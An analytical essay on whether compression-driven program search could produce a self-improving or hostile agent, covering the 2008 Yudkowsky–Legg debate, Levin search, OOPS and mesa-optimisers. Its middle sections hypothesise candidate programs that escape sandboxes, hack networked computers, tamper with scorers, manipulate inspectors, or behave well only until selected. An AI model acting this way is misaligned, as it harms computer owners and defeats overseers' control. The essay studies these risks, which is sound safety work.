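# Could a search over compression programs discover a self-improving or unsafe agent?

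## The 2008 exchange and the ideas it rests on

Program search is a way of making software in which a computer generates candidate programs, scores each on some task and keeps the best. If the task is to predict data, such as text or sensor readings, a natural score is how small a candidate can make the data, because predicting well and compressing well are the same task. Could a search that aims only for short encodings find a program that contains a self-improving AI, or one that breaks into other computers?

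Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, raised both possibilities with the researcher Shane Legg in 2008, in two sentences of a comment under one of his own blog posts. Another commenter replied that a search using a theorem prover would never do this, Legg partly conceded, and the conversation moved on. Nobody in the thread specified a search procedure or estimated how large a program it could find, so the argument needs considerably more detail before anyone can judge it.

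### Why prediction and compression are the same task

Here, a predictor is a program that uses the earlier symbols in a sequence to assign probabilities to the next one. A compressor is a program that encodes data in fewer bits so that a decoder can restore it exactly. A compressor can use a predictor's probabilities to encode each symbol. A symbol that the predictor gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a symbol with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3.

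Code lengths depend on probability because short codes are scarce. Suppose a text uses four letters, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 have the lengths the formula gives, 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and a decoder can always tell where each one ends. They average 1.75 bits per letter, while a code that used the same number of bits for every letter would need 2.

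Most probabilities are not powers of 1/2, and arithmetic coding handles them. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, at each symbol, shrinks it to the share that the predictor gave that symbol. The final width equals the probability that the predictor gave the whole text. Specifying a number inside the interval takes about −log₂ of that width in bits, plus at most 2 bits of overhead for the entire file. The decoder runs the same predictor on the symbols it has already restored, gets the same probabilities and reverses the steps one by one.

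Better predictions mean smaller files. For example, a file might contain 1,000 binary digits, of which 900 are ones. If a predictor always assigns equal probability to one and zero, encoding the file takes 1,000 bits. If it always assigns a probability of 0.9 to a one, each one takes about 0.15 bits and each zero 3.32 bits, for a total of roughly 469 bits. Overconfidence makes files larger because a symbol that was assigned a 1% chance takes 6.6 bits when it occurs.

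We can also turn a compressor into a predictor by appending each possible next symbol to the data so far and comparing the compressed sizes. A continuation that compresses to 3 bits fewer than another counts as 2³, or eight, times as likely.

People who build language models usually judge them by perplexity, which, as *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* explains, amounts to measuring how well a model would compress a body of text. The same page has a section titled "Text Compression is Equivalent to AI", which starts from Alan Turing's imitation game, where a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation. The intuition behind this strong claim is that knowledge helps with prediction. Someone guessing the next word of a chemistry textbook, for example, does better by knowing chemistry. Taken far enough, a search for the best compressor is therefore a search for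 something that captures a great deal about the world, which is why anyone would worry about what it might find.

### The exchange under "Dreams of Friendliness"

The exchange began on 31 August 2008 with Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness*, which attacked an idea that he said people kept reinventing: the "Oracle AI", a superintelligence that only answers questions and never acts in the world. Yudkowsky argued that such a machine needs goals to decide how to think, although its proponents tend to assume it needs none. It has to plan what to learn, condense sensory information, choose one answer from all possible responses and, on his assumptions, improve its own source code until it is intelligent enough to give useful answers. Almost no arrangement of a computer's memory does any of this, so Yudkowsky held that finding one that does takes strong optimisation, whatever people call it.

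This conflates producing an outcome with choosing actions in order to produce it. One commenter, writing later under the same post, pointed out that a kettle boils water because it can do nothing else. A general problem solver with the goal of boiling water might look the same from outside, so the definition of an agent has to depend on how the program works internally. An agent is a program that chooses actions by their expected effect on some goal. A chess program that compares moves by how likely each is to win is an agent, though only within the game. A self-improving program is one that changes its own code or methods to do better at its task, including at making further changes. The ordinary file compressor GZIP is neither an agent nor self-improving, because it only replaces repeated strings with short pointers to earlier copies and gives common symbols shorter codes.

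Legg came to the discussion from the theory of prediction. In June the University of Lugano had accepted his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), which he wrote under Marcus Hutter, and two years later he would co-found the AI company DeepMind. The safe oracle he had in mind was much more passive than the one in the post. It would combine the data it received into one very large probability distribution, which people would consult by reading off, for example, the chance of one event given another. It would not try to gather information or form subgoals. Legg thought the danger came from the people using it, who might notice that its predictions would improve if they modified it slightly to collect its own data.

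Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He replied that a superintelligence of this kind would have to infer arbitrary programs that describe its environment and run them to see what follows. If someone asked it what a typical "UnFriendly" AI would do, meaning one with goals hostile or indifferent to ours, its distribution might then contain a working copy of such an AI. Fallible humans would build the sandbox around that copy (the execution environment meant to keep a running program from affecting anything outside it), and the copy might also produce information that tempts or manipulates whoever inspects the distribution. In this scenario the agent appears as part of a model of the world because someone asked about agents, while his later scenario doesn't require such a question.

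Vladimir Nesov, another regular commenter, argued that assembling accurate beliefs is a narrow target like any other, so the machine would have the usual subgoal of acquiring resources to compute its answer more accurately. Legg didn't see why it would. He replied that the algorithm takes in some data, updates the distribution and halts. He called it "just a really fancy version of GZIP", running on an absurdly large computer. Tim Tyler linked a paper by Steve Omohundro on the drives that goal-seeking AI systems would tend to share, including a drive to acquire resources, but Legg answered that it did not apply. I think Legg's argument is stronger here, because a narrow target implies that somebody or something had to work towards it, and in GZIP's case that work ended when the programmers finished.

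In reply, Nesov asked why a PC running a complicated algorithm is as harmless as a rock, while some kinds of AI would try to compute outside their box. He guessed, while acknowledging gaps in his answer, that the dangerous kind models the world in enough detail to cover both its own hardware and that hardware's surroundings. In such a model, a calculation inside the box is just one way of arranging matter to produce the result. Other arrangements, such as using a second computer, might produce it faster, and they count as ordinary ways of doing the job unless something rules them out. Legg found this intuitively plausible. He wrote that GZIP on a giant computer is still GZIP, but that the line between such systems and ones that treat their environment as a computing resource might be very thin, which would be bad news.

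Yudkowsky then introduced the search, asking Legg to suppose that the super-GZIP looks through a space of arbitrary compressive Turing machines and finds an algorithm that predicts future input far better than anything in its standard library. In this scenario, the algorithm does so well because it contains a self-improving, unfriendly AI, because it has hacked the machine's internet connection and taken over unguarded computers, or both.

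A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer in which a finite table of rules moves a read-and-write head along an endless tape, one cell at a time. It can compute anything that an ordinary computer program can, so "arbitrary Turing machines" means, in effect, any program. Yudkowsky added that he meant efficient machines and not classic ones. He did not elaborate, but he was presumably concerned with running time. To check whether a text of a million symbols reads the same backwards, a classic one-tape machine has to shuttle between the two ends and needs on the order of a trillion steps, while an ordinary computer needs about a million. With efficient machines, the scenario concerns programs that could finish on real hardware.

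The scenario is consistent with nearly everything Legg had claimed. The search procedure can be as passive as GZIP, with no goals and no model of its surroundings, and the trouble comes from a program that it finds and runs. A self-improving AI could win the contest by predicting well, without any contact with the outside. Breaking into other machines requires a working route to them, and would improve the score because more computing power allows better predictions.

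In the reply about theorem provers, a commenter imagined searching all compressors for provably efficient ones, where efficiency depends on how running time and output size grow with the input. The commenter expected that this would never create an AI that takes over the internet. A theorem prover constructs or checks formal proofs, so the search would analyze a candidate's code and would not need to run it. It is less clear how much the search could find. Legg (2006) had already argued in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematics can establish about prediction algorithms beyond a moderate complexity.

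Legg conceded to Yudkowsky that "if it starts running arbitrary compression code that could be a problem". But he said he had meant something less open-ended, an advanced version of something like context tree weighting, with vast amounts of data and hardware.

### Context tree weighting

Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, predicts each bit of a sequence from the few bits just before it, its context. For every context up to some maximum length, the algorithm counts how often a 0 followed and how often a 1 did. If a context has come up eight times and a 1 followed seven times, the estimate for another 1 is (7 + ½)/(8 + 1), or about 0.83. The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance how much context matters: after a 0 the last bit may be enough, while after a 1 it may take four. Each such pattern forms a tree, and with contexts of up to five bits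 there are 458,330 possible trees. The algorithm averages over all of them, with more weight on the simpler ones, by means of a recursive formula:

P(s) = ½ K(s) + ½ P(0s) P(1s)

Here K(s) is the probability of the bits that followed context s, computed from the counts for s alone. The contexts 0s and 1s extend s one bit further back. When s has the maximum length, P(s) equals K(s). With this formula, each new bit changes the counts for only six contexts.

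The method weighs hundreds of thousands of hypotheses, but all of them are tables of the same form. Learning changes the numbers in the tables, not the algorithm. More data refines the counts and more hardware allows longer contexts, but neither makes the algorithm write and run a new program. This is a solid reason to think the method is safe from Yudkowsky's scenario, at least in its standard form. Legg left open what an "advanced" version might include.

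Context tree weighting is less general than Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that predicts by averaging over all programs and that no computer can carry out exactly. *Learning Universal Predictors* lists context tree weighting among the practical approximations to that ideal. Legg knew this gap well, because earlier that year he had presented results with Poland and Zeugmann indicating that no implementable algorithm can learn all computable data (*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, 2008). He accepted that his machine might fall short of what Yudkowsky would call an oracle, and Yudkowsky then asked whether it could infer Newton's laws.

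### Where an agent could get in

A program search has five steps: generating candidates, running them, scoring them, selecting a winner and using it. The people in the thread were often talking about different steps.

Generating candidates can be as simple as listing every string of bits in order of length. A string that is stored but never run does nothing, even if it encodes a dangerous program. But if the generator is itself a capable program that proposes promising code, the generator could be the agent. Context tree weighting avoids this issue because it generates no programs.

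The break-in would happen while a candidate program was being run, before the search had selected anything. A candidate that reached the network during its trial run could do its damage and then come last, so the hacking program doesn't have to be the winner, as Yudkowsky described it. The main advantage of the theorem-prover search is that it skips these trial runs.

The search scores each candidate by the length of its encoding in bits, regardless of how the candidate made its predictions. A 469-bit encoding gets the same score whether the candidate used legitimate statistical methods or stolen computing time. A candidate that could tamper with the scorer might not need to predict anything to score well.

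Selection favours the shortest description length, which is the number of bits in the program plus the number in the data encoded with its help. The program's length is included because otherwise a candidate could be selected just for containing a copy of the data. A self-improving AI's predictions would have to shorten the encoded data by more bits than the AI itself takes up, and its total would have to be lower than that of every simpler candidate. A program could also predict well in order to be selected and behave differently afterwards.

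Someone then runs the winning program on new data, perhaps for years and with more computing power than it had in the trial, and acts on its output. Legg's worry about people who tinker with a passive machine applies at this stage, and so does Yudkowsky's worry about output that manipulates its reader. Even the theorem-prover search reaches this stage, because once it has proved that a compressor is fast and compact, someone will want to use that compressor.

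## How a program search works and how large a program it can find

The most thorough program search imaginable would try every program there is. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff worked out how such a search would predict. Imagine feeding random bits, as a program, to a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the chance that its output begins with x, the data seen so far. Each extra bit of length halves the chance of hitting on a program by accident, so

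M(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to the end of another program on the list. We predict the next symbol by comparing M for each possible continuation.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with a run of zeros. One short program prints zeros forever, and a longer one prints ten zeros and then only ones. Suppose they are 20 and 30 bits long and no other program fits the ten zeros seen so far. Their weights are 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻³⁰, a ratio of 1,024 to 1, so the chance of another zero is 99.9%. If a one comes instead, it rules out the first program, and the prediction then follows the second.

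Program lengths depend on the computer, and Neth points out that the second program could be the shorter one on an oddly designed computer. Even so, the method's total error is limited. If the shortest program for the source of the data has K bits, the expected squared errors over an endless sequence add up to at most K × ln 2 (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*). For a 100-bit program, that limit is about 69.

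No computer can calculate M(x), however fast it is. Suppose a program has printed the ten zeros and then run for a billion steps without printing anything else. It might be about to print a one, or it might never print again, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding up the weights of those that have produced x so far. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how close it is.

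*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a simple version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument that no computable predictor can learn every sequence a program can produce. For any computable predictor, a program can produce a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a bit that it rated at 50% or less. The predictor never learns this sequence. Any real search therefore has to leave out some programs, and Neth argues that two searches with different cut-offs may go on giving different predictions however much data they receive.

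### Levin search and its cost

Leonid Levin's universal search, which dates from 1973, covers all programs but gives longer ones less time. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, sets it out as a loop:

1. Set a time limit T of one step.
2. Run each program p for up to 2^−length(p) × T steps, including the time it takes to generate the program and check its answer.
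3. If no program solves the problem, double T and repeat step 2.

For example, suppose there are only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111. When T is 16, they get 8, 4, 2 and 2 steps. If program 10 needs 7 steps to solve the problem, it fails in this round and succeeds in the next, when it gets 8 steps.

In general, a program of length L that needs t steps gets enough time once T reaches about 2^L × t. The shares add up to no more than 1, so each round takes at most T steps. Because T doubles each round, all the earlier rounds together take no longer than the last one. The whole search therefore takes at most about four times 2^L × t steps.

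Achille and Soatto (2026), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, put this in terms of any task where a computer can check the answer. A universal solver needs at most about 2^L times as long as the best specialised solver, where L is the specialised solver's length. The factor stays the same however large the problem gets, which makes the method look excellent in theory. (Hutter later reduced the factor to nearly 1 with a search through proofs, at the price of a possibly huge fixed cost.)

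Compression doesn't quite fit the loop, because nobody can tell whether a shorter encoding exists, so it's unclear when to stop. The search can avoid this problem by setting targets, such as an encoding 1% smaller than the best so far.

A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, would take about 32,000 years to use up a budget of 10³⁰ steps. Since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, a search with that budget could reach programs of about 100 bits, or a dozen characters of text, but only if they finish in a single step. Scoring a predictor on a gigabyte of text means running it on about a billion symbols, which lowers the limit to 70 bits. A computer a thousand times faster would add 10 bits. A 1,000-bit program, which is still only 125 characters, would need about 10³⁰¹ steps.

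Faster hardware does little to increase the size of the programs the search can find. Schmidhuber considered a computer with the mass of the Sun, running at a proposed physical limit of about 10⁵¹ operations per second per kilogram. In one minute it might find a 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps, but 300-bit programs of this kind would stay out of reach for centuries. The table extends the calculation to a computer with the mass of the galaxy (about a trillion Suns), ignoring the time signals would need to cross it.

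| Computing budget | Longest program that runs in 1 step | Longest that runs in 10⁹ steps | Longest that runs in 10²⁰ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ steps | 100 bits | 70 bits | 33 bits |
| Mass of the Sun, one minute (10⁸³ steps) | 276 bits | 246 bits | 210 bits |
| Mass of the galaxy, ten billion years (10¹¹¹ steps) | 368 bits | 338 bits | 302 bits |

### How long a self-improving agent would have to be

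Nobody knows the length of the shortest self-improving agent, and the available estimates are crude. One comes from the human genome, which has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 6 billion bits. Together with a living cell to read them and years of experience, those bits are enough to produce a person who can do AI research. This estimate is probably much too high, since much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

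Schmidhuber's own search program, which can make small changes to the way it searches, gives a sense of how small a self-improving program might be. It solves simple puzzles and filled a dozen pages of C, most of them comments. If just one page of 2,000 characters were essential, and each character compressed to two bits, the program would be 4,000 bits long. Blind search would need about 10¹²⁰⁴ steps to find it. A better encoding might be several times shorter and still be far beyond anything in the table.

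Much shorter agents may exist in theory. An agent could be little more than instructions to go through every possible plan, work out each plan's results under every program that fits the evidence, and carry out the best plan. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, works roughly like this. A time-limited version might take only a few hundred bits in a convenient language, but it would be about as slow as the exhaustive search it runs.

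The trade-off between length and speed came up in the discussion of *Computation Hazards*, a post on the forum LessWrong about harm that might come merely from running very large computations. The post uses Solomonoff induction as its extreme case because, taken literally, it runs every algorithm, including any dangerous ones. One commenter doubted that brute force could reach the region of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ even if someone turned the whole galaxy into a computer. Schmidhuber's figures put the galaxy's limit far lower, at about 10¹¹¹.

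The same commenter suspected that the accidentally dangerous programs are mostly those that run for a very long time relative to their length, and that any search designed to be tractable will avoid them. Levin search does avoid such programs. With 10³⁰ steps in total, it gives a 60-bit program a little under 10¹² steps and drops the program if it needs more. The claim that dangerous programs are mostly slow ones is a guess. An efficient agent could be long and fast, as the human brain suggests, in which case its length would put it out of reach of a blind search.

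So if candidates must contain everything they use, blind enumeration will not find a self-improving agent unless a surprisingly short and fast one exists. But Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that a program's length depends on what resources it can use. On a computer with internet access, a 28-character command can fetch the whole text of *Hamlet*, and a similar command can download a trained language model. At 8 bits per character, 28 characters come to 224 bits, which is still too long for a blind search on any real computer. But if the programming language has a single instruction for downloading a model, that instruction may take only a few bits. The 100-bit limit is therefore reassuring only when candidates have no access to such outside resources.

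### How guided searches reach large programs

Programmers regularly get computers to find programs far longer than 100 bits by using the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. Suppose the target is a 1,000-bit program and the score rises with every correct bit. A search that flips one bit at a time and keeps the improvements needs at most 1,000 trials. If the score rises only when a whole block of 20 bits is right, each block takes up to 2²⁰ trials, and all 50 blocks take up to about 50 million. If the score doesn't rise until all 1,000 bits are right, the search takes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trials. The number of trials depends mostly on how many bits the search has to get right at once before the score rises.

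Evolutionary search takes small steps of this kind. It randomly changes programs in a population, or combines parts of two of them, and keeps the versions that score best. Each generation therefore consists of variations on programs that have already done well. *Computation Hazards* underestimates this selectivity when it suggests that such a search might act as a random sample of all algorithms. Its reason is that the search has no information about what kind of algorithm it is running until it has the score. The older systems also covered only a small part of program space. Most of those Schmidhuber surveyed in the early 2000s did not allow loops.

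Schmidhuber's alternative, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), applies Levin search to a series of tasks and permanently stores each program that solves one. On the next task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on new programs, which can copy and edit the stored code. A program can also change the probabilities with which OOPS picks the instructions that follow it.

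Schmidhuber tried OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, and OOPS got no credit for partial solutions. After a week on a personal computer, it had not got beyond three disks. Schmidhuber then started again with an easier task, writing n ones followed by n twos. OOPS found a general program for that in about seven hours. Within about three more days, it found a program that solves the Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks, and it ran this program on up to 30 disks, which takes more than a billion moves.

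The first three of the winning program's ten instructions raise the probability of the instructions from the ones-and-twos program, and the other seven solve the puzzle. Raising those probabilities increased the chance of finding the solution from 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is like shortening the solution from 44 bits to 33. Schmidhuber estimated that this made the search about a thousand times faster.

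A candidate program altered the search that was running it and did better as a result, which is self-improvement on a very small scale. It could do this because Schmidhuber had provided an instruction for altering the search. He also chose the easier task and gave the most relevant instructions a head start, so much of the guidance came from a person. But the experiment shows that the limits in the table above apply to each new jump, not to the total size of what a search can build, because a well-chosen series of tasks can add many jumps together.

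Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, gets much more information from each trial. The program is a fixed arrangement of simple calculations, and the search adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. After the network predicts some text, the search uses calculus to work out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would have made the encoding longer or shorter. It then adjusts all the weights slightly at once, each in the direction that would have shortened the encoding.

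A network with a billion 16-bit weights is 16 billion bits long. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training this network on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁰ operations. With the same number of operations, a blind search would reach programs 67 bits long.

If the search scores candidates by their full description length, those 16 billion bits are added to the network's score. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reports that large pretrained models compress worse than standard algorithms once the size of the weights is included. A strict compression search would therefore choose such a network only if it had an enormous amount of data, enough for the network's predictions to save more bits than its weights add. Ordinary training scores only the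 predictions, not the size of the weights.

The remaining method is to have a language model propose code. Achille and Soatto treat such a model as a learned probability distribution over programs, which can replace the fixed share 2^−length in Levin search. If the program we need has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it will write the whole program about once in 23,000 attempts. Finding a program of 1,000 instructions by picking each one at random from the 73 in Schmidhuber's experiment would take about 10¹⁸⁶³ attempts.

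Achille and Soatto also prove that past data can at best halve the search time for each bit of information the data share with the solution. Past data might help little with most exotic programs, but a model trained on much of the internet has processed a great deal of text about AI agents, self-modifying code and computer break-ins. A program related to these topics could take thousands of bits to specify in a blind search but quite few in a search that starts from the model.

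### Whether a path of rising scores leads to an agent

A guided search can build up an agent only if the intermediate steps improve the score, or if its generator can produce the remaining changes in one step. Biological evolution has no foresight, yet it produced agents, because survival depended on useful action from the start, long before any animal could plan. A compression search on a fixed file rewards only prediction, and nothing a candidate program does can change the next symbol in the file.

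Some parts of an agent would still be useful for compression. Memory helps with prediction, and so does a model of how the world works. In a file of chess games, a program that works out good moves is more likely to predict what strong players did. These abilities come in degrees, so even a weak version can shorten the encoding, and the search can then improve that version.

Self-modification is harder to reach in this way. A program that rewrites its own code badly will usually predict worse than one that leaves it alone, and an almost complete break-in gains no extra computing power. In both cases the search would get no credit until everything worked, as happened to OOPS with the Hanoi puzzle.

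OOPS got past that obstacle because an easier task supplied some of the parts it needed. A language model could skip the intermediate steps by proposing complete code for an agent, much of it adapted from examples. It is much harder to see how a search that makes small changes to a simple predictor and scores them on a fixed file would reach a self-improving agent. This argument rests on the lack of a known path, so it is weaker than the arithmetic argument against blind search.

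### How closely trained networks match the ideal

An agent might also arise if training brings networks ever closer to the ideal, the Solomonoff prior, because whatever dominates that prior should then eventually appear in them.

Genewein and colleagues explain why training might lead in that direction. Suppose we train a network on sequences from many sources. The predictor with the lowest average error is a weighted mixture of all the sources, which shifts its weight towards those that fit the sequence so far. If the sources were all possible programs, weighted by 2^−length, this mixture would be Solomonoff's predictor. *Learning Universal Predictors* moved towards this by training networks on the output of random programs with limits on length and running time.

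Genewein and colleagues review experiments in which networks matched exact Bayesian prediction on non-trivial sources, but large language models match it less well. If the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor's forecast should stay the same on average after it generates more data itself and updates on them. Falck and colleagues, whose work the review discusses, found that leading models systematically fail this test. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues found that small networks generally did poorly on kinds of data missing from their training, such as audio for a network trained only on text and images.

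Ebtekar and colleagues think that frontier AI systems roughly approximate the ideal, but they call the evidence preliminary. Part of this evidence is that if we pick at random among the weight settings that let a wide network fit the data, we are disproportionately likely to get one that a much narrower network could imitate. Narrow networks are a little like short programs, so this resembles Solomonoff's preference for short programs. It is not known whether the result extends to short programs in general.

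*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff prior. Wan and Mei turn the model into a set of programs, each containing an encoded text and some bookkeeping. The combined weight of these programs never exceeds M(x) and rises as the model's predictions improve. However, the same can be done with any predictor, including a poor one, so the proof doesn't establish that the model is close to the Solomonoff prior. The proof also builds the model's parameters into the reference computer, so their billions of bits don't count toward the programs' lengths.

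*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that a predictor can match the ideal mixture very closely on average and still predict some sources badly. Suppose that a predictor's encodings are on average only 0.01 bits longer in total than the mixture's. Its extra squared error, averaged over all sources, is then less than 0.007. Suppose also that the mixture gives some opening sequence a probability of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. Because this opening almost never occurs, we could replace the ten million predictions after it with coin flips and stay within the 0.01 bits. For a source that always begins with this opening, all ten million predictions would be useless.

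In the worst case, the extra error grows in proportion to 2^K, where K is the length of the shortest program for the source. After the rare opening, a program could switch to coin flips or to quite different predictions, and its average score would hardly change as long as the new predictions were not too confidently wrong.

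## Whether the best predictor would contain an agent

A real search may miss what the ideal search would find, and it is unclear whether even the ideal search would find an agent. It would select one only if the agent's length plus the length of the data compressed using its predictions came to less than the same total for any simpler program.

People who expect the best predictor to contain an agent often run three claims together:

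- The winning program contains an internal optimiser, a part that itself searches for good options.
- The internal optimiser has goals about the outside world.
- The internal optimiser improves its own methods.

An internal optimiser doesn't need to have goals about the outside world or be able to improve itself. A chess program searches through moves, but its goal concerns only the board. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* contrasts this with human reasoning, in which a chess move can be a step towards winning a tournament, collecting the prize money, renting a car and driving to the supermarket for milk. Schmidhuber's OOPS improved its own search by raising the probability of useful instructions, but it had no goal beyond the puzzle it was solving.

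Yudkowsky's self-improving, unfriendly AI requires all three claims to be true, and each needs its own evidence. We should expect an internal optimiser only if we know that searching for answers during the run works better than storing answers or rules in advance. We should expect goals about the outside world only if we have a reason to think the optimiser would consider effects outside its own calculation. Self-improvement makes sense only if the run is long enough for the benefit of better methods to outweigh the extra code needed to find them.

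### Why a predictor might search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an optimiser: a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. The paper coined the word "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that is itself an optimiser, meaning the whole network and not a smaller agent inside it. A kettle boils water without searching for a way to do it, and we likewise can't tell from a program's behaviour alone whether it is an optimiser.

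By this definition, even GZIP arguably contains a small internal optimiser. It shortens a string by searching the previous 32 kilobytes of the file for earlier copies and keeping the longest match it finds. So an internal optimiser is not alarming in itself. Whether one is dangerous depends on how general its search is and what its goal covers.

One argument for expecting a more general search starts from the limit on computing time, which forces a predictor to choose among the calculations that might help it predict the next symbol. Yudkowsky made this point in *Dreams of Friendliness*. Langosco (2022) added in *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* that a capable predictor makes thousands of decisions per second about which inputs to attend to, which computations to run first and when to stop and answer. Training has tuned these decisions to improve its predictions.

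However, a program can make good choices without searching for them. A weather model might use a finer grid wherever the air pressure changes quickly because a programmer wrote that rule. The argument shows that a good predictor needs some way to allocate its computation, but fixed rules may be enough.

The other argument is that a search can replace a long list of answers. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long maze, where listing every turn takes many bits but a general method for solving mazes is fairly short. In a file of mazes, each followed by its solution, a solution with 100 choices between left and right takes 100 bits to store. A 2,000-bit maze solver is therefore shorter than the stored solutions once the file contains more than 20 mazes.

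### When an internal optimiser pays for its length

We can do the same calculation for ordinary text. Suppose that adding an internal optimiser makes the program 10⁷ bits longer. On a text of 10⁹ characters, the program and compressed text together get shorter if the optimiser saves more than 0.01 bits per character. On a text of 10⁶ characters, it would have to save more than 10 bits per character, which is impossible if each uncompressed character takes up only 8 bits.

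The real limit is tighter. If the rest of the program already compresses the text to 1 bit per character, no addition can save more than 10⁶ bits on the shorter text. The search could therefore select an internal optimiser only if it were smaller than that.

The search might also leave out the optimiser because something simpler saves most of the same bits. Suppose our optimiser saves 0.02 bits per character on the longer text, for a net gain of 10⁷ bits. A table of common phrases might take only 10⁶ bits to describe and save 0.015 bits per character, for a net gain of 1.4 × 10⁷ bits. If the optimiser mostly predicts the same phrases, adding it to the table might save only another 0.005 bits per character, or 5 × 10⁶ bits in total, which is half the number needed to describe the optimiser. The search would therefore keep the table and leave out the optimiser, even though the optimiser predicts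 better.

The same calculation applies to a module that improves its own methods. Suppose this module also takes 10⁷ bits and spends the first half of the long text working out better methods, which save 0.05 bits per character in the second half. It saves 2.5 × 10⁷ bits, for a net gain of 1.5 × 10⁷ bits.

But the search could instead select a program that contains the better methods from the start. These methods would save 5 × 10⁷ bits over the whole text. If storing them takes 3 × 10⁷ bits, the net saving is 2 × 10⁷ bits, and this program compresses better than one with the self-improving module. If storing them takes 10⁸ bits, they add more bits than they save, and the self-improving module compresses better. Self-improvement therefore has the largest advantage when the better methods are long but the program can work them out quickly from the data.

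A longer run doesn't necessarily change this comparison. On a text ten times as long, both versions save far more bits, but if the module still needs 5 × 10⁸ characters to find its methods, the ready-made version stays ahead by the same 5 × 10⁶ bits. The longer run helps self-improvement only if it leaves time for further improvements or contains material that requires new methods. A program can also learn much from a long text without new methods, as context tree weighting does.

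These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show that the length of the data matters a lot, and that a compression search might not select an agent even if the agent would predict well.

### Which tasks and searches favour internal optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues expect internal optimisers to be more useful when a task is more varied. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. The best chess and Go programs at the time looked ahead through possible moves, because those games have too many positions to prepare for each in advance.

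They express this with a small formula. It measures the work of a search in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options, so 20 bits are enough to pick one option out of about a million. Suppose that training can do P bits of work in total and that the program will face N situations, each of which calls for completely different behaviour. If training spends everything on ready-made behaviour, each situation gets P/N bits. Alternatively, training can spend f(x) bits on building an internal search that does x bits of work in whatever situation comes up. Each situation then gets

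(P − f(x))/N + x

This is more than P/N whenever N is greater than f(x)/x. For example, a search that does 20 bits of work and takes 2,000 bits to build is worth having when there are more than 100 situations. If P is 10,000 bits, building the search reduces the work per situation from 1,000 bits to 820 when there are 10 situations, but raises it from 10 bits to 28 when there are 1,000.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One of them, that each case calls for completely different behaviour, fits text particularly badly. The same spelling and grammar help with nearly every sentence, so ready-made rules are more useful than the formula implies.

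Another reason text favours internal search is that people wrote it. People plan, argue and solve problems, so a program that predicts their writing well may need to reason about how someone would pursue a goal. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the program could then use the same machinery to do its own optimising. This reason would not apply to a search trained on the positions of planets.

The search procedure also matters. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on program length to favour internal optimisers and a penalty on running time to work against them. Bogosort, a joke sorting algorithm, illustrates why. It shuffles a list at random until the items are in order. The program is very short, but it takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. A search that ignores running time might select a program like this, while a search with a strict time limit would favour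 a longer, faster one.

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, used this difference to challenge the argument that search saves space. Gradient descent normally adjusts a network whose size and number of operations are fixed in advance, so making the program shorter gains little. Vendrov imagined a network with 50 steps in sequence and 100 million operations per step, or 5 billion operations in total. If the network compares 100 options, it can spend only 50 million operations on each, and it might do better to spend all 5 billion on working out one answer directly.

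Vendrov allowed for exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes, where there may be no shortcut that beats searching. The argument is also compatible with goal-directed programs that don't compare many options, such as an elaborate version of a thermostat, which measures the gap between the actual and desired temperature and acts to close it.

In the comments, the researcher John Wentworth objected that Vendrov was using too narrow a notion of search. Wentworth defined general search as any process that takes in many kinds of problems and returns plans that solve them. People do this mostly by breaking a problem into parts and using analogies, and they consider few complete solutions. Vendrov agreed that people may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities directly, but called this "not very search-like".

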